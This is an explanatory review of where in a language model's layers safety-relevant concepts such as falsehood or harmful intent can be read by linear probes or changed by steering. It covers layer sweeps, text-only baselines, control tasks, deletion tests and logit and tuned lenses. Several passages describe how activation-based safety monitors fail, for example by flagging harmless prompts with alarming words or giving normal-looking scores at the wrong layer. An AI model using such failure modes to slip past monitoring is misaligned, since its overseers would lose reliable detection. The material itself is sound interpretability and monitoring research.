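# Which layers to search for safety-relevant concepts, and how training data, model size and pretraining objective change the answer

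## What it means for a concept to lie at a certain depth

A large language model takes in a text and predicts the next word by passing the text through a stack of layers, often between a dozen and a hundred. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Many properties that a person could name, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful, leave a recognisable pattern in these numbers. We call these properties concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word more widely, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units with no human name. Safety work mostly needs concepts that people can name, because someone has to label examples of them.

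Two safety tools depend on finding these patterns. A monitor feeds activations from a running model to a small classifier, usually a linear probe, which raises an alarm when it detects something like a harmful request. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does. Using either tool requires choosing a layer, so people say things like "deception is at layer 20", which can mean at least four different things.

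### One sentence through a transformer

One dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) pairs the false sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" with a true version ending in "United States Army".

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It tends to split rare words into several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model received as "Libert" and "arian". A lookup table called the embedding then gives each token a vector, which is 3,584 numbers long in Qwen2.5-7B, for example. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output.

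A layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Write h₀ for the embedding, and aₗ and mₗ for what attention and the MLP add at layer l. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues give the whole process as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

and therefore

hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₗ + mₗ).

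After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding, a matrix that turns it into one score for every word in the vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared each layer's output with the stream it joined in Llama 3.1 70B, and found that layers in much of the first half tend to erase what is there, while those in the second half strengthen it. Still, a concept written at layer 12 is usually present at layer 13 too, so it is slightly odd to ask for *the* layer of a concept.

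Whether a concept can be found also depends on the token. In these models a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the vector at "Bruce" cannot contain the falsehood at any depth. The first token whose vector can contain it is "Marine". Wu and Wei's simpler probe takes its activations from the last token of the prompt, which can draw on the whole statement.

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 20 is at 0.71 in a 28-layer model and at 0.25 in an 80-layer one. Researchers who count layers from zero often divide by the last layer's number instead, which shifts the figures by a few hundredths. Some evidence supports using relative depth for these comparisons. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of the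 14B model, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth.

### Why people look in the middle

The first layers combine tokens into words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) split words that a model normally receives as one token and checked whether the model recovered the whole word. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model made nearly the same predictions as for the unsplit word, but when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if a new word had begun with the d. Across twelve models, this joining took up the first 6 to 30% of the layers. A model can hardly represent a statement about the Marine Corps as false before it has assembled the name.

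The last layers of a language model work towards predicting the next word. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four stages: joining tokens, building features, turning features into candidate next words, and sharpening the final choice. During the second stage, probes for properties such as place and time improve considerably, but the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to earlier layers, shows almost no progress towards the final prediction. That progress begins about halfway through the model.

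Csordás and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier tokens barely changed predictions for later tokens, although the same layers mattered for the token being predicted at the time. This test used only ten maths problems, but the logit lens also showed a change at the same depth.

The middle layers can therefore hold features that are about neither spelling nor the next word, so they are a reasonable first guess about where to search. They are only a first guess because Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages fuzzy, and a model doesn't have to delete an abstract feature before the last layer.

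### Four meanings of "at layer 20"

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. Two of the four meanings of depth rely on observation and two on intervention. A hypothetical network shows how these meanings can place the same concept at different depths.

Suppose a ten-layer model answers every request with "Sure" or "Sorry", and one slot in its residual stream holds a number for how harmful the request is. Layer 2 writes an estimate based on alarming words, which is right 80% of the time. Layer 4 cancels whatever value is in the slot and writes a new estimate based on the whole sentence, which is right 95% of the time. Layer 6 uses this number to write "Sure" or "Sorry" elsewhere in the stream, where the unembedding reads it. Layer 9 corrects the remaining errors in the slot, too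 late to affect the answer.

| "The concept is at this layer" means | How to test it | Answer in the invented network |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read it there | Train a probe on the stream after that layer | Layers 2 to 10, best from layer 9 |
| It is first readable there | Find the earliest layer where a probe passes a chosen score | Layer 2 |
| The model uses it there | Remove it from that layer's input alone and see whether answers get worse | Layer 6 |
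| Changing it there changes behaviour | Alter it in the stream after that layer and watch the answers | Layers 4 and 5 |

Layer 9 has the best probe score and is a good choice for a monitor, but steering there doesn't work because the answer has already been determined. Steering at layer 2 also fails, because layer 4 erases the change.

Real models show the same kind of gap. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model (layers 0 to 27) that takes text, sound and images. The probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20 and peaked at layer 27, but steering worked best between layers 18 and 20. Adding a "joy" vector at layer 18 raised the answers' joy score by 0.15, as measured by a separate classifier. Adding it at layer 27 raised the score by 0.02, the same as a random vector. With thirty prompts, the margin of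 error around 0.15 just reaches zero, but a larger sweep over all 28 layers showed the same pattern.

The best layer for steering can come after the best layer for reading, so steering a little before the best reading layer may not work. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers image models that count objects. A probe on the token that summarises the image passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that token's activations changed the model's count only in the final layers.

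The wiping-out at layer 4 also has a real counterpart in *Stories in Space* (2026). Steering at one layer, chosen because probes did well there, had an effect that vanished within a few layers. The effect of steering over a range of layers lasted through to the output.

Whether a model *uses* a concept is the hardest of the four to establish. The usual test is to delete the direction a probe has found and measure how much the model's performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) ran this test on Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, after fine-tuning it to track how deeply brackets are nested. A probe could read the nesting depth within the first few layers and read it best at layer 11, the last. Deletion reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points, though with a spread of 19 points between training runs.

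Jiang then shows that the concept survives this deletion. Suppose the stream holds the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe has learned to read the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read y from the second copy without loss. If the later layers rely on the first copy, the model's performance collapses even though y is still present, but if they rely on the second, performance doesn't change and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model never needed y. In Jiang's experiments, newly trained probes performed almost as well after a single deletion as the original probes had before it.

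The remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance. On a different task, tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even sum, this removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed about 2%. Some of the information still remained in most of the runs on pretrained models.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read three properties of a bracket sequence. Removing two of them had almost no effect, while blocking the model's access to the third, the most recent unclosed bracket, ruined its performance. This is strong evidence that the model uses the third property. The two near-zero effects show disuse only if a newly trained probe also fails to read those properties after the removal.

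Changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a representation does not prove that the model normally uses that representation either. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector that steers refusal may be just one of several representations of refusal, spread over several layers.

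### Four quantities that go by the name of scale

People often ask whether concepts move to a different depth as models "scale up". Scaling up can mean any combination of more training tokens (the amount of text the model has processed, including repeats), more varied text, more parameters (the values that training adjusts), and more layers.

The Pythia models make it possible to separate the effect of parameter count from that of layer count. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order. Models with more parameters did not always have more layers. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion model has 16, while the 2.8- and 6.9-billion models both have 32.

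They also trained a second set of models, in the same eight sizes, on a copy of the text with near-duplicates removed. That copy has only 207 billion tokens, so they went through it about one and a half times to reach the same total. The two sets therefore differ only in the variety of their text. They also saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, over the course of training.

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that truth is easiest to read at relative depth 0.7 in the smallest Pythia model and at 0.5 in the largest. More training data can't explain the difference, because the largest model was trained on no more data than the smallest. The models differ in parameters and layers, so comparing them gives no direct information about the effect of training on another trillion tokens.

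It is also unclear which way an indirect inference about training data should run. The smallest model was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 25, so in one sense the smallest is more heavily trained. To learn about the effect of data, one has to compare checkpoints of a single model, or otherwise identical models trained for different lengths of time. Using checkpoints takes less compute, but a model stopped halfway differs somewhat from one whose training was planned to end there.

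Wu and Wei use "data" to mean the labelled examples for training the *probe*, which they vary from 32 to a million, not the pretraining data. Their main results compare finished models of different sizes and can be used to predict how well a probe will do on a larger model, but they don't show what happens to a concept as pretraining goes on.

### Why a layer number does not carry over

Wu and Wei note that each new model needs its own probe, because a probe trained on one model's activations does not work on another's. It is easy to retrain the probe but forget to reconsider the layer number, which can correspond to a different relative depth in the new model. In the Pythia family, layer 16 is two thirds of the way through the 410-million-parameter model but is the last layer of the 1-billion-parameter model.

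Relative depth fixes that mistake but does not guarantee a good layer. When Wang and colleagues ran the same emotion probes on three unrelated models, the best reading layer was the last of 28 in one, layer 25 of 32 in another and layer 10 of 36 in the third. For their single-layer probe, Wu and Wei try relative depths of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 on most models, and choose again for every training run.

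A poor choice of layer is also easy to miss. A probe on the wrong layer still scores every request, and the scores look normal until someone checks them against labelled examples from the new model. A steering vector at the wrong layer can leave the output fluent and unchanged, which is also what happens when the steering method itself doesn't work.

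## Searching the layers with probes

A layer sweep trains one probe per layer on the same examples and compares the scores. It takes little compute because a single pass of a text through the model produces the activations of every layer. Most claims about which layers represent a concept are based on layer sweeps, but small choices in how a sweep is run can shift the answer by half the network's depth.

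### The procedure

The search starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. For truth, a pair could be the true and false sentences about Bruce Darnell. The false ending should be true of somebody else, as in Wu and Wei's pairs, so that the same endings appear in true and false sentences and the ending alone doesn't reveal the label.

The next step is to run every text through the model and save the residual stream after each layer, always at the same token. The embedding is saved too, as layer 0, to show how well a probe does before the model has computed anything. Layer numbers need checking at this point, because neither of the following mismatches produces an error message. Jiang notes that a widely used software library returns the stream *before* each layer for Pythia models, but *after* each layer for Mamba, a family of models that carry a running state instead of using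 attention. The last entry for Pythia has also gone through a final rescaling, so it isn't the same kind of quantity as the others.

Then fit a probe at each layer. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns an activation vector h into a probability that the concept is present:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight per dimension of the stream, w·h is the weighted sum, and b shifts the threshold. Training picks the w and b that minimise

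−Σ log(probability assigned to the correct label) + λ‖w‖²

where λ penalises large weights and so limits overfitting. The penalty matters for a sweep because a bad value can produce a dip in the curve that has nothing to do with the model. In one of Jiang's tests, a penalty that was much too strong took a layer's score from 0.978 to 0.418.

The simpler alternative is a difference-of-means probe. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊ and those of the negative examples to get μ₋. Then

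w = μ₊ − μ₋ and score(h) = w · (h − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2)

and a positive score means that the concept is present. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1), so a new vector (2.6, 4) scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and counts as positive. There is no penalty to tune. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses a close relative, cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋), which ignores the length of h and looks only at its direction.

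After that, score each probe on examples it has not seen, preferably of another kind: train on birthplaces and test on military service, or train on single sentences and test on conversations. Both halves of a pair must go on the same side of the split. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out why the change of material matters. Take a difference-of-means direction from one kind of data and use it on another. If the scores on the new data are roughly bell-shaped, the error rate is about

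Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

where u is the vector between the two class averages in the new data, σ is the spread of the new scores, α is the cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose ‖u‖/2σ is 2. When the two directions coincide (α = 1), the error is 2.3%. At α = 0.5 it is 16%, and at α = 0 the probe is guessing. This is the optimistic case, because the formula places the threshold at the midpoint of the *new* data, which one can only find with labels from it.

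α can change with depth. In DINOv3, an image model, Yang and colleagues found that the direction for shape became more consistent between colours in deeper layers. A layer can therefore tie with its neighbours on familiar data and beat them on unfamiliar data, and a sweep that tests only on familiar data will miss this.

The last step is to plot the scores against relative depth. AUROC works well for this, but if accuracy is used instead, the labels should be balanced. Jiang trained probes to count open brackets in Python code, where deep nesting is so rare that a probe on Pythia-160M reached 86% accuracy at the input layer. Overall accuracy and accuracy averaged over the classes differed by as much as 55 points. Near the ceiling, it helps to plot the error (1 − AUROC) as well, because AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 look alike on a chart even though the second probe has half the error of the first.

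The whole procedure has to be repeated for each concept. In Jiang's small four-layer transformers, a probe could read the nesting depth of brackets almost perfectly after the first layer. In a model with the same architecture trained to track whether a sum of bits was odd or even, the probe's performance was only about a tenth of the way from chance to perfect after the first layer, and it became perfect only after the last.

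### Why "the best layer" is often a tie

Once a layer writes a concept to the residual stream, the concept usually stays there, so probe scores typically rise across the layers and then level off. Among the layers on the flat part of the curve, which one scores highest depends on which examples happen to be in the test set.

Here is an invented eight-layer model, with probe accuracy (in %) on two test sets of 1,000 examples each.

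| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set A | 61.0 | 74.5 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.0 | **96.2** | 95.9 |
| Test set B | 60.2 | 75.1 | 87.6 | 95.9 | **96.3** | 95.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |

Layer 7 has the highest accuracy on test set A, at relative depth 0.88, and layer 5 has the highest on test set B, at 0.63. Layer 7's lead over layer 4 on test set A is only four examples out of 1,000, or 0.4 points, and an accuracy of 96% on that many examples has a standard error of 0.6 points. Somebody who compared two models this way might therefore mistake noise for the concept moving a quarter of the way down the network.

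Jiang's rule is to choose the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 points of the maximum. The cut-off is 95.7 (96.2 − 0.5) on test set A and 95.8 on test set B. Layer 4, at relative depth 0.50, is the first to reach the cut-off on both sets.

The same problem occurs in real networks. On the bracket task, probe accuracy was exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers in every small architecture that Jiang trained. Four training runs of a small Mamba model differed only in their random seed, and the "best" layer was layer 2 in two of them and layer 3 in the other two. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 2 reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14%, while deleting it at layer 3 had no effect. Averaging these results would have made the training runs seem to differ greatly, when the difference came from a tie-break that selected different layers.

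The rule is a convention, and it too can give a different answer after a small change in scores. If layer 4 had scored 95.6 on test set A, the rule would have chosen layer 5. On a curve that climbs slowly throughout, a small change in the maximum could move the choice much further. The margin should also suit the size of the test set. With 200 examples, 0.5 points is a single example. The rule finds the first layer where a concept is about as readable as it ever gets, which is one useful meaning of "where the concept is" but not the only one. It is often more accurate to report the whole plateau, "layers 4 to 8", and use some other criterion to choose within it.

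Whatever rule is used to choose the layer, the chosen layer's score will be slightly too high, because taking the highest of several noisy scores favours layers that scored well by chance. Testing that layer on examples that weren't used to choose it gives a fair estimate.

### 175 concepts, readable at every layer

The largest of these sweeps shows barely any peak. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 concepts, including animals, emotions, professions and code constructs, at every layer of four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each concept they listed 50 words or word pieces. They then passed every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and kept only the sign of each number in the residual stream, without training any probes.

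A dimension is informative if its sign differs between the concept's tokens and all the others. Let p₊ be the share of the concept's tokens for which the dimension is positive, and p₋ the share among the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is then

(1 + |p₊ − p₋|) / 2

A dimension that is positive for 90% of animal words and 10% of other words scores 0.9. A concept's score is the score of its best dimension. With thousands of dimensions to choose from, even random lists of words score above 0.5, so the baseline is about 0.63 to 0.65.

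Averaged over concepts, the score was between about 0.85 and 0.92 at every layer of every model. Within a model, the best and worst layers differed by at most 0.056. The scores peaked at relative depths of 0.34, 0.53, 0.59 and 0.67, so reporting only the peaks would make the models appear to disagree sharply.

Nalagatla and colleagues also counted how many concepts they could find without labels. For each token in a fixed seed set, they collected the tokens with the most similar sign patterns, split them into clusters, and kept the clusters whose members agreed more than expected by chance. For "France", one cluster held names for Paris and another held countries such as Spain and Italy. This count did depend on depth. In all four models it was high near the embedding, fell to its lowest point at 22 to 33% of depth, and rose again in later layers.

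In the same activations, labelled concepts were about equally easy to detect at every layer, but the number of groups that clustering could find was U-shaped across the layers, with its low point around a quarter of the way up. Someone who used the number of groups to locate concepts would therefore avoid those layers, even though labelled concepts were about as easy to detect there as elsewhere.

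The choice of layer still matters for a safety monitor. To detect a false statement, a model has to combine several words, because no single token marks the statement as false. The embedding matrix could separate nearly all of the 175 concepts before any layer had run because a token read in isolation carries its own identity, and knowing that a token is "dog" is enough to know that it is an animal. Training also matters, since models with random weights yielded none of the concepts in two cases and 11 in a third.

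The method picks up some context. When a word had two meanings, such as "train" or "seal", in 69 to 83% of cases it scored higher for the concept in a sentence that used the matching sense. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but well below the near-perfect detection of isolated tokens.

### When the words give the answer away

A probe for harmful requests can score well by detecting words like "bomb". Its accuracy is then typically high at the first layer and flat across later layers, because word identity is available from the start. A flat curve like this gives little evidence about where the model represents harm.

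*False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes for malicious prompts on the first, middle and last layers. All of them did well on data like their training data but much worse, by similar amounts, on other data. A sweep that tested only the familiar data would therefore have made all three layers look good. Probes also flagged as malicious 40 to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

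Tracing a probe's score back to its inputs can expose the same problem. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that two features in a model's first layer carried most of the signal for a toxicity probe. For a sentiment probe on film reviews, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to praise and criticism, so it probably detected film reviews rather than sentiment.

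The simplest check is to train a classifier on the prompts without using the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits four such classifiers, all logistic regressions, using the same training and test splits as the probe. The first uses word counts, with more weight on rare words. The others use pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The best of the four, which was the character-based classifier, becomes the baseline.

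If this baseline comes close to the probe, results on the dataset cannot show whether the probe detects the concept or just words. This is common, as on the 14 public safety datasets where Wu and Wei could run such a test, word counts alone reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the word-count classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation sets.

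Beating the baseline is stronger evidence when the examples were chosen to make the baseline fail. Nalagatla and colleagues built a detector for harmful prompts from a few words about weapons and violence. Across eight models, it separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers. When the harmless prompts also had charged wording, it reached 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of the models by 19% of depth, and 0.79 in the eighth. Some of the early success came from vocabulary, but most of it remained on these harder prompts. This is decent evidence that some information about harm is available early, and the harder prompts are better for comparing layers.

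### When the probe learns the task by itself

A probe is also a trained model, and a powerful one can work out the answer from information that the language model never combined, in which case the score reflects the probe's own abilities.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a 17. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which number. They defined

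selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. A linear probe on the first layer got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy came with a much greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 at almost no cost in accuracy, whereas dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

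For a sweep, their comparison of layers is more unsettling.

| Linear probe on | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers above the word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's first layer are more accurate, but those on its second layer are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gives higher accuracy because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. A comparison with untrained layers using accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about grammar.

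Two papers criticize selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. The task also removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy depends on more than the probe. In its experiments, control accuracy dropped substantially for every probing method when a random model replaced the trained one.

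The second objection seems right, and the table above supports it, because the same type of probe's score on the control varies by layer from 65% to 76%. Selectivity depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can identify words at that layer, so it is a poor number to maximise when choosing a layer. Low selectivity is still a good warning. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model, and Barez and colleagues likewise treat low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell what the probe has picked up.

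Safety datasets need a different control, because whole prompts rarely repeat. Jiang shuffled complete label sequences between texts and retrained the probes. Accuracy stayed at the baseline at every layer, which rules out leaks between training and test data, but not memorisation of things that recur, such as a person's name or a jailbreak template. One could test for that by giving each name or template a random label and measuring how well the probe learns the labels.

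### When the model doesn't use what the probe reads

A sweep can pass all these checks without showing whether the concept affects the model's behaviour at the winning layer. Jiang ran the deletion test, described earlier for Pythia-160M, on two more models with the same bracket task. The losses below are shares of above-chance accuracy, averaged over four training runs.

| Model (layers numbered from 0) | Probe reads best at | Loss from deletion there | Deletion hurts most at | Loss there |
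|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (0–11) | Layer 11 | 19% | Layer 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M (0–23) | Layer 22 | 4% | Layer 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M (0–23) | Layer 23 | 1% | Layer 19 | 46% |

In each model, the layer where deletion does the most damage comes several layers before the layer where the probe works best. The sizes of the losses are uncertain because the spread between runs is about 20 percentage points, and for Pythia-410M the spread is larger than the loss itself. The order of the two layers is more reliable, though it comes from small models on an artificial task.

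Deleting one direction leaves other copies of the concept behind, which can make a model seem not to use a concept that it does use. Jiang's four-layer models show this on two tasks, tracking odd and even sums and tracking how three objects had been shuffled. Deleting the probe's direction removed at most 4.9% of above-chance accuracy in every architecture, a result usually read as showing that the models don't use what the probes found. But when Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 were gone, the loss was between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting equally many random directions removed less than 4%.

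The random comparison is essential. On the bracket task, all the runs reached the limit of 100 directions, and deleting that many random directions made the models lose 31 to 64%. The result was clearer for the transformer at 32 directions, where it lost 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

The way a probe is fitted can also make deletion tests misleading. People often rescale each dimension to have the same spread before training a probe, then convert the weights back by dividing by the original spread. Dimensions that hardly vary end up with large weights, so the activations may barely differ along the final direction. Deleting that direction then does little, for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the pretrained Mamba model on odd and even sums, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, compared with 89% for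 the wider deletion. Jiang disregards single-direction results unless the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

A model's use of the information that identifies a concept can also be one-sided. While the model was running, Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs that identified a concept, and the scores of the concept's words fell. Forcing the signs towards the concept had no effect. To make the concept appear in generated text, they had to push on a nearly separate set of dimensions, which they took from the unembedding.

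In the four-layer models, Jiang found only one convincing case of a model not using information that a probe could detect, in a single training run of Mamba on odd and even sums. After 23 deletions at the last layer, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the model still solved the task. Information about the answer may have remained in a nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss.

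## Reading layers through the model's vocabulary

A lens uses the model's own unembedding to turn the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of words. It needs no labelled examples and, unlike a probe, is not limited to the concept it was trained on, so it is a quick way to see what a layer might contain. But training fits the unembedding to the last layer only, so a word can appear in the list much later than the layer where the model first represents the concept, and sometimes it never appears.

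### The logit lens

A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats the stream after layer l as if it had come out of the last layer, and finishes the computation from there. First it rescales the stream hₗ with the model's final normalisation, then it multiplies by the unembedding W_U, and then it applies softmax, which turns the word scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

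pₗ = softmax(W_U · Norm(hₗ))

At the last layer, this is simply the model's prediction.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, for example, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) give Llama-2-7B four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur". The last layer correctly ranks 花, the Chinese for "flower", first. In the intermediate layers, the top word is the English "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

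The invented ten-layer network that answers "Sure" or "Sorry" shows the method's weakness. Suppose its stream has two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and one for the answer. The unembedding uses only the second number, because its vectors are (0, 1) for "Sure" and (0, −1) for "Sorry".

After layer 4, the stream for a harmful request is (3, 0). Normalisation divides this by its root mean square, 2.12, to give (1.41, 0). Both words score 0, so the lens gives each a probability of 50%. Layer 6 then writes the answer to the stream, which becomes (3, −3), or (1, −1) after normalisation. The scores are now −1 and 1, so the lens gives "Sorry" a probability of 88%.

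The harm estimate was 3 both times. A probe can read it after layer 4, but the logit lens shows nothing until layer 6, and then it shows a refusal rather than harm. The logit lens detects concepts late because it can detect them only once the model has converted them into the form used for output.

### English words in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues used the lens to test whether Llama-2 works in English when the prompt is in another language. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. They picked 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly from the lens. The models had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

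For translation and gap-filling, neither the English nor the Chinese version of the word got noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English version's probability then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese version's overtook it near the end. In the 80-layer model, the lens spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40, then put it mostly on English from layers 41 to 70 and on Chinese from layer 71 onwards.

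It would be easy to conclude that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. Wendler and colleagues resist this, because most of the stream has little to do with any word. They measured

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, word) / average of cos²(word, word)

where the top averages over all word vectors in the unembedding and the bottom over all pairs of them. E was about 20% for most of the network and rose to 30% only in the last ten layers. Their reading is that the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language, but that lie closer to the English words than to the Chinese ones. I.e., the lens shows the nearest word, and in a model trained mostly on English the nearest word is usually English.

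That seems the better interpretation, though the lens can't prove it because it can't detect anything outside the directions of the words. The pattern was also weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. When it repeated Chinese words, all of which were single tokens, the Chinese version rose alongside the English one. Mistral-7B, from another company, behaved like Llama-2, but both models date from 2023 and the tasks were very simple.

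The halfway point is the least certain part of the result. The lens found no "flower" in the first 40 layers, but the model could have represented flowers at layer 20 in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

### The tuned lens and its common words

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to fix this mismatch with a learned correction for each layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it as

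tuned pₗ = softmax(W_U · Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ are the only parts that training changes. It picks them to minimise, averaged over many texts,

KL(p_final ‖ pₗ) = Σ p_final(v) · log(p_final(v) / pₗ(v))

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. This quantity is zero when the lens gives the same probabilities as the model's last layer. The training target is thus the model's own output, which causes two problems.

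One drawback of the tuned lens is that it learns to predict the model's output even when the layer represents something else. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. If a middle layer represents "flower" and the model then outputs 花, a well-trained tuned lens maps the first to the second and hides the English stage.

The other problem is that the lens can rank common words highest even when a layer contains nothing useful about the next word. In that case, the loss is lowest when the lens gives the same probabilities for every text, equal to the average of the model's final predictions. Words like "the" have the highest probabilities in that average, and the vector bₗ can produce it without using the activations.

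Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top words were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early words had changed by the last layer. They conclude that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it as they take in context. At the same early layers, the logit lens instead ranks mostly rare words highest, which they attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

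So is the guess in the model or in the lens? Gupta and colleagues ran several checks:

- They compared the average probability of each word under the tuned lens with its average at the last layer, and the two matched. The logit lens gave common words far too little.
- They trained new lenses in which the word "the" counted a thousandth as much in the loss. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top word in the early layers.
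- They pointed out that every layer's lens has the same loss, yet common words dominate only early on.

The first check doesn't help much, because a lens that ignores its input would also match the averages. The third has the same weakness, since a lens falls back on averages only where the layer offers nothing better. The second is harder to explain away, though it tested only one word. If the lens had merely learned the frequency of "the" from its loss, we would expect the word to drop far down the list.

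*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives evidence for the other side. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, Aₗ had almost no effect. With bₗ removed, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens, so nearly all of its advantage in those layers came from bₗ, a vector that is the same for every text.

The findings come from different models, so they could both be right. The difference hardly matters to somebody searching for a concept, because an early-layer list that is mostly "the" and "of" gives little information about the particular text. An easy check is to run the lens on the activations of an unrelated text and see whether the list changes.

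The same doubt affects one of Gupta and colleagues' results about depth. They recorded the first layer at which the model's final word ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this was around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They take this to mean that easy words need less computation. But if a lens shows "the" by default, it will be right from the start whenever the final word is "the". They found a similar pattern when they measured the layer at which a word entered the top ranks for good, but the default could explain this too, since "the" could stay in the top ranks from the start.

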